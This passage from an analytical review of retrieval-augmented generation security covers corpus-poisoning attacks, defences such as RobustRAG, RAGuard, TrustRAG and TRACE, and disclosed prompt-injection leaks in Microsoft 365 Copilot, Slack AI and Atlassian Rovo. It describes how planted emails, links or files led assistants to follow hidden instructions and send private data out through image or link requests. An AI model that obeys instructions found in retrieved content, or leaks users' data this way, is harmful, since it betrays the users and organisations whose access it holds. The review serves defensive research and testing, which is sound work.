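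The fall to 13% may therefore apply only to attackers who must hide their text in a long document, and perhaps only to this way of hiding it. An attacker who can submit their own short page could avoid most of the splitting. The paper is also inconsistent about why CRCP works. According to its text, the reranker score is the most important component, but in its results table, removing the coherence component caused a larger loss.

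### Confundo and rephrased questions

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its set-up more clearly. The attacker can't inspect or query the target system, and hides one text of up to 40 tokens, or about 32 words, in a longer document. The system cuts documents into chunks of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, and passes three to the generator. These chunks are roughly five times as long as the 128-character chunks of Nie and colleagues. Hu and colleagues chose this size because it gave the most accurate answers on a set of validation questions.

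Confundo is a small language model that researchers trained to write planted texts. During training, they split each text at a random point and rewarded the model for the more effective half, so that at least one half would still work after a cut. They also rewarded texts that worked with several wordings of the target question. In a test with Llama 3 8B as the generator, Confundo succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, while the next-best attack, AuthChain, succeeded on 54%.

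Rephrasing the questions lowered Confundo's success by 7% and that of the older attacks by a further 40–50%. PoisonedRAG lost only ten percentage points when Zou and colleagues rephrased its target questions. Their test planted five unsplit texts per question, while Hu and colleagues planted one inside a longer document. Changes in wording may therefore matter more when an attack has less text to rely on.

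When Hu and colleagues left out the training for splits and rephrasing, the retriever still returned the planted text for 91% of the questions, but the attack succeeded on only 59%. The signal retention rate measures only retrieval, so it would not capture most of that loss.

Hu and colleagues found that a reranker had little effect. Confundo still succeeded on 78% of the questions and AuthChain on 55%. Nie and colleagues probably got a different result because their reranker also selected which chunks reached the generator, whereas Hu and colleagues describe only reordering entries that the system had already retrieved.

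PoisonedRAG may again have been at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues print one example of its planted text, and it doesn't begin with the target question, although the question is half of the attack's design. If the other planted texts were like this one, the comparison understates how effective PoisonedRAG is.

### Whether a weak result gives false comfort

Hu and colleagues warn that an operator who tests a system with older attacks may get a low success rate and wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Their reasoning is sound, because an attack can fail simply because it was designed for a different pipeline, and its failure is then little evidence of how an attack built for the pipeline under test would perform. Nie and colleagues call for more realistic tests and conclude that CRCP is a greater practical threat than the older attacks.

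The evidence that adapted attacks work again is narrower, because each team designed both the winning attack and the comparison, and may have run PoisonedRAG in a weakened form. Operators may still be at risk, however. If an old attack fails only when its text is inside a long document, an attacker who can post a short page can still use it.

Neither team added competing correct documents, as RAG Security Bench did. Hu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved entries and Confundo kept its lead, but the extra entries didn't necessarily contain the right answer. When RAG Security Bench added 30 correct texts per question, even the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fell to 20% on Natural Questions. Adapted attacks have overcome chunking, reranking and rephrasing in the systems tested so far, but nobody has shown that they overcome a corpus with many correct answers.

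A high success rate shows that the system under test has a weakness, but a low rate doesn't rule one out, because attacks the tester didn't try might still work.

### Systems that search repeatedly

A system that searches several times gives a planted document more chances to appear but also more chances to be contradicted. *KidnapRAG* (2026) reports that such systems resist older attacks better because they can ignore weakly relevant documents and continue with the user's question. Its attack plants three documents. The first attracts the initial search, the second leads the system to rewrite its query, and the third supplies the attacker's evidence. This attack beat older ones on several systems without access to their prompts or models.

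*FORGE* (2026) describes a similar weakness in deep-research agents, which divide a question into parts, search for evidence on each and write a long report. Early evidence changes the research plan, so one hostile document can lead the agent to run searches that return more of them. A test that scores only the answer to a single search can't detect this.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three designs of search agent with 17 language models. The researchers wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. In each case, the user asks an innocent question and the researchers add one fake web page to the genuine results of the first search. Later searches return only genuine results, so the agent can correct itself.

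The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design, which searches once with the user's exact words. Reasoning models and agents that made better use of their searches were generally more resistant. Misinformation that was hard to verify caused the most failures.

The 90.5% figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues kept only cases where the fake page could mislead a baseline agent, and they set the false events after the models' training cut-off dates, so the models couldn't check them from memory. They also made sure the first search returned the fake page. To gauge how often real searches return poor sources, they examined 8,933 top-ranked results and classed 4.3% as content farms or similar sites. In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, turning search on changed an agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards a risky or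 unproven treatment.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied how hostile text could reach an agent. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents and found that 17–23% of the retrieved URLs belonged to sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker could add a comment to such a page without knowing the user's question or the agent's searches.

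The researchers tested this without changing the live web. Their software intercepted the agents' search results and added the attacker's text to a page when the search engine returned it. In one example, 12 words added to a Reddit search extract led an agent to recommend a restaurant that doesn't exist.

Across the tests, the altered page reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. The abstract says that 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's text. The introduction uses the same range for reports that named the promoted product or place, counting only runs in which the agent received the altered extract. If the introduction is right, the rate across all runs is

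chance of a mention = chance that the agent receives the text × chance of a mention once it has

This gives a range of 22% (0.57 × 0.38) to 39% (0.76 × 0.51). The researchers instead added the text to full Reddit threads in another test, where it made up at most 4% of the words. When the agent received the thread, 30–53% of the reports named the target.

Even this test gave the attacker some help. The researchers chose pages by watching the agents' searches, whereas a real attacker would have to guess them using a public search engine. They also assumed that moderators would leave the text in place. Neither they nor Dong and colleagues attacked proprietary agents, because both methods require control over the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-written content, so the same route of attack exists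 for that agent.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites their work as evidence that editing a high-ranking page works better than adding a new document, and notes that RAG experiments almost always test added documents. It also lists a newer benchmark, HAE-GEO, which tests ten search agents on 72,039 clean pages and 770 planted ones at each of three levels of attack. Planted pages make up about 1% of the total at each level, compared with nearly half of the index in some of the small laboratory tests.

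### What a valid test must copy

To test the handbook assistant, an operator could start with a private copy of the production system and its corpus. The copy should keep the same chunk size, measured in the same units, and the same rule for where to split the text. It also needs to use the same reranker and pass the same number of chunks into and out of it.

The retriever's scoring rule alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In RAG Security Bench, the Phantom attack never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity, but it succeeded on 97% of the questions when the retriever used the dot product. The generator also matters. All ten models that Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the others.

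The test corpus should include the duplicates, outdated notices and contradictions found in the real one. Keeping only one correct passage per question may overstate the risk, and writing extra correct passages for the target questions may understate it. It makes sense to report results separately for facts that appear in many documents and facts that appear in only one.

Test questions should come from users and keep their spelling mistakes and follow-ups. Many systems rewrite the user's latest question using earlier messages in the conversation. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that this made attacks less effective, because the rewritten question no longer matched the one the attacker had prepared for. A test that feeds the attacker's exact question to the retriever would not show this effect.

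The planted text should enter by a route that an attacker could use, such as a customer review, a supplier's file or an edit to an existing page, and pass through the same software as any other document. A tester who puts it directly into the index can't find out whether the importer would have stopped it. Hu and colleagues added text to the code of an invented academic's web page, where human visitors couldn't see it. A RAG system built from the page's code could then answer only two of the 40 questions it had previously answered correctly. An importer that kept only the visible text would probably have removed the attack before indexing.

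## Trials and proofs of defences against planted documents

To support a claim that a defence works, researchers can either prove that no attack within stated limits changes the answer, or run known attacks and count how many succeed. A proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within its limits. Researchers can run trials on almost any system, but the results depend on the planted documents they use, and in many published trials those documents were unusually easy to spot.

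### Answering from each passage separately

When all retrieved passages share one prompt, a single planted passage can affect how the generator uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

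With multiple-choice questions, each answer counts as a vote. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages and the attacker can plant up to *k′* of them. The planted passages push out the *k′* lowest-ranked genuine ones, which leaves *k* − *k′* genuine votes. The attacker can't change the result if, among those remaining votes,

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

since the planted passages can add at most *k′* votes to the runner-up.

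Suppose the handbook assistant retrieves ten passages and must decide whether the carry-over limit is five days or 25. Without an attack, five days wins by seven votes to three, and the three lowest-ranked passages all support five days.

| Planted passages | Genuine votes left (five days – 25 days) | Lead | Worst possible result | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–3 | 3 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 2 | 5–3 | 2 | 5–5 | No |
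| 3 | 4–3 | 1 | 4–6 | No |

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the user's question and every detail of the defence. An attacker who can rewrite genuine passages is more dangerous, because each rewritten passage can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "five days" and "the limit is five" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The generator then answers the question using only the remaining keywords. At the settings Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two of ten answers, so one planted passage could not introduce a new word. It could still cause a word that had appeared in only one genuine answer to be kept. To certify a question, the researchers list every set of keywords that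 an attacker could cause to remain, run the generator on each set, and record the worst score.

For longer texts, a second version combines the generator's predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the generator assigns when given each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, which limits the influence of any one passage.

### What the guarantee costs and assumes

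The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten retrieved passages, one of which the attacker may plant. The first row uses voting and the others use keywords. A language model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task | Score without the defence | Score with the defence, no attack | Guaranteed score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short-answer news questions | 61% | 64% | 34% |
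| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely lowers accuracy on these short questions, but it lowers scores on the biographies by about ten points. The guaranteed scores are lower bounds, so real attacks may do less damage. In a trial against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, for example, the keyword version of the defence cut the attack success rate from 38% to 9%. Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages, so an operator can do it for a test set but not for a live question.

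RobustRAG's guarantee depends mainly on the attacker controlling few of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues consider one in ten realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to own most of the top results. However, PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question, and the guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested RobustRAG with more planted documents than its guarantee covers. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 27% of the questions with one planted document, 63% when three-fifths of the retrieved documents were planted, and 83% when all were.

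The defence also needs several genuine passages that answer the question. If the carry-over rule appears in only one chunk, the generator should reply "I don't know" to most of the others. RobustRAG lowers its keyword threshold when few passages produce an answer, so that it doesn't discard everything. With one genuine answer of five days and one planted answer of fifteen, both numbers would survive, and the generator would have to choose between them without being given either passage. Questions that require facts from two passages are also a problem, because the generator never receives the passages together. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

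Xiang and colleagues measured a running time 1.2 to 3.7 times that of an ordinary system, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. The number of separate calls to the generator is similar, so the gap may depend on whether the software runs them in parallel.

### Filters that score documents

If planted documents could outnumber genuine ones, an operator needs to remove them before they reach the generator. Most filters check for side effects of how attackers write or place their texts.

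One such side effect is odd wording. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the strings of unrelated words that HotFlip produces score high. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use its logarithm:

f(R) = −(1/|R|) × Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | the words before rᵢ)

Here R is the text, |R| is its length in words, and rᵢ is its i-th word. An average over the whole text can hide a strange opening followed by fluent prose. The RAGuard filter therefore cuts each text in half and removes it if the two halves have unusually different scores, if either half has an unusually high score, or if the text is unusually similar to the question. The thresholds come from a sample of 1,000 documents. A score or similarity is unusually high if it exceeds 97.5% of the sample's values, and a difference between halves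 is unusual if it falls outside the middle 95%. RAGuard also retrieves 15 documents instead of five, so that some genuine ones remain after filtering.

Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3.8% of the documents planted by the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. A filter that scored the perplexity of each whole text missed 40.7% of the planted documents and flagged 69.7% of the clean ones. It is unclear how RAGuard's similarity threshold was set. The paper describes setting it from randomly sampled documents, but almost any document that a search returns from a corpus of 2.7 million will resemble the question more than 97.5% of random ones do. Applied literally, the rule would remove nearly everything retrieved, so the threshold used in the experiment must have been set another way.

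TrustRAG first filters the retrieved documents by similarity, because planted texts written for the same question tend to resemble one another. It sorts the documents into two clusters by their vectors and checks whether a suspiciously tight cluster also shares much of its wording. In the second stage, the generator writes what it can about the question without using the documents, compares this text with the documents that passed the filter, discards those that conflict, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

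The two stages stop different attacks. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the clustering stage alone reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 98% to 6% when all the retrieved documents were planted. With a single planted document there was no cluster to find, and the rate fell only from 73% to 50%. Adding the second stage reduced it to 9%. That stage relies on what the model learned in training, and the same model could answer 70% of these questions without any documents. A model has no such knowledge of a private staff handbook, so the result may not hold for questions about one.

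*SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a similar two-stage defence that clusters the whole corpus and removes documents too close to a cluster's centre. This could also remove genuine documents, such as copies of a notice that a company has posted in several places.

ReliabilityRAG uses contradictions between retrieved passages to filter out planted ones. A language model checks each pair of passages, and the filter keeps the largest group in which no two contradict each other. This can fail if the attacker plants several passages that agree, since they may form the largest group.

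*RevPRAG* (2024) examines the generator rather than the documents. The researchers run successful attacks, record the generator's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as it writes the false answers, and train a detector to recognise the pattern. The operator needs access to the model's inner workings, which rules out most models rented through an online service. Because the detector learns from examples, its performance on unfamiliar attacks has to be measured using attacks that were not in its training data.

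### Tracing a false answer to its source

Tracing methods look for the documents behind a particular answer. RAGForensics starts after someone has reported an answer as wrong, so it can't protect the first user who receives a false answer. It gives a language model the question, the answer and the retrieved documents, and uses specially written prompts to identify the documents responsible, which the operator can then delete.

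*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for finding the false answer before the generator gives it. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a document pushes the generator towards a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:".

influence of token i = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖, with the gradient taken at xᵢ

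Here x is the document as a list of token vectors, xᵢ is the vector of token i, and y is the fixed opening. A large value means that a small change to the token's vector would greatly change the probability of the opening. TRACE collects the five most influential tokens in each document, joins neighbouring ones into phrases, and keeps the phrases that recur across documents. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the opening. It raises an alarm if the same tokens again have a strong influence in several documents.

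At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks with nearly all the generators tested. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, it detected 99% and took 1.2 seconds per question, while the researchers' own version of RAGForensics detected 96% and took nine seconds. The paper also reports a false-positive rate under 10%, but at a stricter setting. At a balanced setting, tests on three generators gave a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 13%. These two rates are a better guide to what an operator could achieve because they come from the same setting.

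TRACE detects agreement between documents, which also occurs among genuine ones. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets of search results in which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and the false-positive rate on these sets rose to 39%. A rule that appears in several genuine documents could therefore trigger an alarm, although the same repetition protects a system that counts votes.

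### The question inside the planted text

RAG Security Bench had already found that detection filters did little against optimised attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) offers a reason why filters still do so well in their own trials. PoisonedRAG's texts start with the target question, so a filter can recognise them without assessing their claims.

Two researchers surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, they could verify that the planted texts contained the target question word for word. In five others, a different feature distinguished the planted texts, such as a false passage repeated up to ten times or planted texts that were all longer than the clean ones. Two used planted texts without the question, and the published material on the remaining six was inconclusive. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use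 in practice. Newer work sometimes does better. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports both the share of planted documents removed and the share of clean ones, although it describes a test setting in which at least three planted documents reach the top ten.

Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the target question from each of PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions, but RAGuard's miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so the rise was due to the deleted question.

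The 93% figure comes from a corpus of about 24,000 documents. Another test used Contriever and clean results from PoisonedRAG's full corpus. On average, 4.79 of the five planted texts reached the top five with the question included, and 2.40 without it. Deleting the question therefore roughly halved the number of planted texts retrieved at full scale, much as in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. But in those experiments the false claims alone still misled the undefended system on most of the questions, so an attacker might well accept fewer retrieved texts to get past a filter like RAGuard.

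Removing the question from the planted texts barely affected TrustRAG's clustering stage. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on sets of five clean and five planted texts, it removed 99.6% of the planted texts that included the question and 98.0% of those that didn't. Zhou and colleagues had tested the complete defence both ways and also found little difference. The planted texts still form a cluster because PoisonedRAG is designed to supply five similar texts per question, and an attacker who plants only one document leaves no such cluster.

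If every retrieved text is planted, a filter that removes everything scores perfectly, so a high removal rate doesn't show that the filter can tell planted texts from clean ones. In the Contriever test, all five retrieved texts were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG's clustering stage passed nothing to the generator for 84 questions.

### Why a good ranking can hide a failed filter

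Most filters give each document a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores independently of the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

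Suppose a filter removes any document that scores above 0.5. Three planted documents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three clean ones score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the AUROC is 1 and the filter makes no mistakes. The attacker then rewrites the planted documents so that they score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Each still scores higher than every clean document, so the AUROC remains 1, but the filter misses all three.

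Kumar and Sahaym produced a less extreme version of this with medical documents. Their planted texts were so much shorter than the clean ones that a detector that only counted words identified them perfectly. They padded the planted texts to normal length with shuffled words, then tested their own filter. The table shows the results next to those for RAGuard on Natural Questions.

| Filter and planted texts | AUROC | Miss rate at the deployed threshold | Miss rate with false positives fixed at 5% |
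|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, question included | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, short texts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's filter, padded texts | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |

Two rows have the same AUROC of 0.953, but one filter misses about a fifth of the planted texts and the other misses nearly all of them. The second filter still tended to score the padded texts higher than clean ones, so a lower threshold would have caught about two-thirds of them while flagging 5% of clean documents. However, an operator would need to know that the attack had changed before lowering the threshold. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped RAGuard much, because its AUROC fell too and it still missed about 80% of planted texts with false positives fixed at 5%.

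Document length caused much of the failure on padded texts. When Kumar and Sahaym removed length from their filter's inputs, its miss rate on padded texts fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. The planted texts in its training data were short, so the filter had learned to treat length as evidence that a document was clean. TrustRAG's clustering stage had no such training, but its miss rate on the padded texts also rose, from zero to 82.7%.

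The study has serious limits. It is a preprint, and seven of the published defences it tests, including RAGuard, are the authors' own re-implementations. In an earlier draft, an error in their version of one defence made it block most clean documents, and they later withdrew the result. They also ran the released code for two filters, TrustRAG's clustering stage and RAGDefender, but not for the others. RAGuard's miss rate was 19.1% even with the question in place, while Cheng and colleagues reported 3.8%, so the two versions or their test conditions differ in some important way.

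The main experiments also cover only four corpora, with 40 test questions for each, one retriever and no reranker. For three of the corpora, the authors generated the planted texts from templates. They propose that the wording and length of planted texts predict where filters will look nearly perfect, but for individual filters and attacks the prediction was in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases. The comparison with and without the question is firmer evidence, because it uses PoisonedRAG's original texts and changes only one thing. It shows that this version of RAGuard depended heavily on the question, which a trial that always includes the question can't reveal.

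### False alarms in ordinary use

A working filter checks the documents for every question, and few questions are targets of an attack. For all the others, the filter can only do harm, by removing genuine documents. RAGuard's thresholds allow it to flag up to 10% of clean documents, because the difference between halves can flag 5% and each of the other two tests 2.5%. If a system retrieves five clean documents and the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is

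1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 0.41

or about 41% of questions. At the 4.3% false-positive rate that Cheng and colleagues measured on Natural Questions without an attack, the figure is about 20%. Errors that cluster, perhaps because a filter handles tables badly, would affect fewer questions but remove more documents from each. RAGuard can fill the gaps from the extra documents it retrieves, which is enough if they repeat the missing information. If the lost document was the only one with the carry-over rule, the employee gets no answer or a wrong one.

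The reliability of an alarm depends on how common planted documents are. Suppose one document in 10,000 is planted, and a filter detects 95% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A corpus of a million documents would then give the following results.

| | Planted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 999,900 |
| Documents flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. In a laboratory test with five planted and five clean documents per question, about 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. Staff reviewing the alarms in the large corpus would read more than 100 genuine documents for each planted one they found.

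For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Checking that a filter achieves this would take tens of thousands of documents known to be clean, far more than the 1,000 that RAGuard uses to set its thresholds.

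## Leaks and manipulation in deployed products

In laboratory trials, researchers put the hostile text into the corpus themselves. An outsider can often do the same to a commercial email assistant by sending an employee a message. Security researchers have used this and similar routes to make well-known products leak private data to outsiders. They usually report the flaw to the vendor and publish it after a fix.

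### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but the mailboxes it searches also contain messages from outside. Researchers at the security company Aim Security showed how a stranger could exploit this, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains. The attack had four steps:

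1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions that the assistant will follow.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work. The retriever returns part of the email alongside her private files.
3. The generator receives all of this as one text. It follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
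4. The employee's software tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything, but she does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Because the attacker couldn't know what she would ask, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on several workplace topics. If the system cuts such an email into chunks, each chunk can match different questions. Chunking weakened the planted texts in Nie and colleagues' experiments, but here it probably helped the attacker, because every section contained the instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a success rate.

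Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list a classifier that screened incoming text for hidden instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could load from. All of them failed, and so did three boundaries that they were meant to protect:

- Text from a stranger entered the same prompt as internal documents.
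- The generator treated part of a retrieved document as a command.
- An answer meant for one employee's screen could send a request to an outside server.

The attacker exploited the employee's access permissions, and Copilot read only what she was allowed to read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the prompt. They accept that this would make Copilot less useful, since it might ignore relevant messages. For example, Copilot needs both a client's email and the internal project plan to compare them for an employee.

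Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft completed the patch in May. Both companies publicly disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025.

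Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected any customers. The company's disclosure also stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw and listed exploitation as "none", according to the public record in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

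The same record contains two severity scores on a ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no account and exposed highly confidential data. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also tamper slightly with information. A flaw can score 9.3 even if nobody has ever used it, because these scores rate the damage an attack could do.

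It is also unclear how many organisations were exposed. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which suggests other settings might have been safer. But Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw and gave it the same official title as EchoLeak, so the two are easy to confuse. The security company Varonis discovered the later flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and named it SearchLeak. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with a request to Copilot written into the link. If she clicks, Copilot's enterprise search treats that text as her own request and searches her email, calendar and files. The attacker puts nothing into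 the corpus. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email with a security code in its title and sent the title out in an image request.

SearchLeak is not an indirect prompt injection in the sense used here, because the retrieved documents contain no instructions. A tester who only planted documents would have missed it, and a filter on retrieved text would have found nothing. As in EchoLeak, the answer made the employee's software request an image, and a Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker. The fix for EchoLeak had not closed every such route.

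Microsoft released its advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026, 11 days before Varonis published. The advisory lists the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action needed from customers, and its exploitation field reads "No". Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5. That is one point below the National Vulnerability Database's 7.5 for EchoLeak, because SearchLeak requires the user to click. The ratings behind the two scores are otherwise the same.

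### Slack AI and Atlassian Rovo

Researchers have found comparable flaws in assistants from other companies. The table puts them in order of publication.

| Flaw | Published | Where the instructions came from | What the user had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | August 2024 | A message in a public channel | Ask a question, then click a link in the answer | Same day |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | An email from outside | Ask a question | Before publication |
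| SearchLeak | June 2026 | A link | Click the link | Before publication |
| Rovo, file attack | August 2026 | An uploaded file | Upload the file and ask for help | None at publication |
| RovoBlast | August 2026 | A link | Click the link | Fixed, date not stated |

Slack AI searched the public and private channels a user could read in a single search. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2024) describes an employee who keeps the secret key to a software service in a private channel. An attacker can't read that channel but can post in a public one. When the employee asks Slack AI for her key, the attacker's message can make the answer include a link that sends the key to the attacker's server if she clicks it.

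The security company PromptArmor reported this to Slack, which first called it "intended behavior", according to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*. Slack then patched it on the day PromptArmor published. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as very limited, since the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

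Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for its project-tracking product Jira and its document store Confluence. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide she found online and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo follows hidden instructions in the guide to collect tickets and documents and open an outside web address with their contents attached. The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening pages.

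PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click too, although the user uploads the hostile file herself. It says the instructions could also arrive in a customer's support ticket, which would make the attack more like EchoLeak. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published on 5 August 2026, when Atlassian still hadn't fixed it. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm the flaw's status after that date.

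Two days later, Varonis published RovoBlast, a separate flaw that resembles SearchLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, a link placed the attacker's request in the user's session, and Rovo's research agent then sent company data to the public web. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

### What a disclosure can establish

Each of these reports shows that an attack worked on a product companies were using, with its real retriever, filters and permissions, which laboratory experiments can't show. A vendor's patch adds some confirmation, because the vendor has more information than the researchers and no reason to admit to a flaw that doesn't exist.

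The reports can't show how common such flaws are. Researchers publish the attacks that work but seldom say how many products they examined or how many attempts they made. Two Rovo flaws in one week may mean that Rovo was unusually weak or that two teams happened to study it at the same time. The number of known flaws also depends partly on what vendors agree to call a flaw, as Slack's first reply shows. Aim, Varonis and PromptArmor also sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to look for alarming cases.

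The reports also don't show how often criminals use these methods. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, and no victim is known. A statement that nobody exploited a flaw is only as reliable as the search for evidence of it. EchoLeak's answer didn't name the hostile email as a source. After the Rovo file attack, a user who reopened the chat found ordinary suggestions about her tickets, and RovoBlast left records that resembled normal research. Vendors may hold network logs that would reveal more, but a lack of customer complaints is weak evidence when an attack is designed to go unnoticed. The Hacker News notes that neither Rovo report contains evidence of real attacks, but that this doesn't establish that none took place.

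### Asking the system to repeat its documents

A single case doesn't show how often a system fails, so an operator has to run tests to measure the rate. The simplest test for leaks is to ask the system to copy out the text it just retrieved. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried this on open language models from several families and found that larger models leaked more. They attribute the leaks to the models' training in following instructions, which also makes the models useful.

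They then tested 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding their own instructions and files. They extracted text from the files of all 25, with at most two queries each. Because the selection was random, this result is better evidence of how common the vulnerability was than a disclosure would be. If fewer than 89% of custom GPTs had been vulnerable, the chance of succeeding on all 25 would have been less than 5%. The figure applies to the custom GPTs of early 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the underlying models.

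In a further trial, Qi and colleagues measured how much text they could get with 100 queries, which they had the GPTs write themselves. They recovered 41% of a book of 77,000 words but only 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words. The larger collection looks far safer until the percentages are turned into words:

0.41 × 77,000 ≈ 31,600 words, or about 316 per query

0.03 × 1,569,000 ≈ 47,100 words, or about 471 per query

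The attacker got more text from the larger collection. The share recovered depends heavily on the collection's size, so a tester should also report the words recovered per query. Limiting each user's queries would slow this attack, but it wouldn't protect a short document that a single query can retrieve.

Copied text is a leak only if the user had no right to read it. An assistant that reproduces the staff handbook for an employee leaks nothing, because every employee is allowed to read it. But if the builder of a custom GPT wanted people to ask questions about a file without being able to download it, reproducing the file is a leak.

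### Inferring that a document is in the corpus

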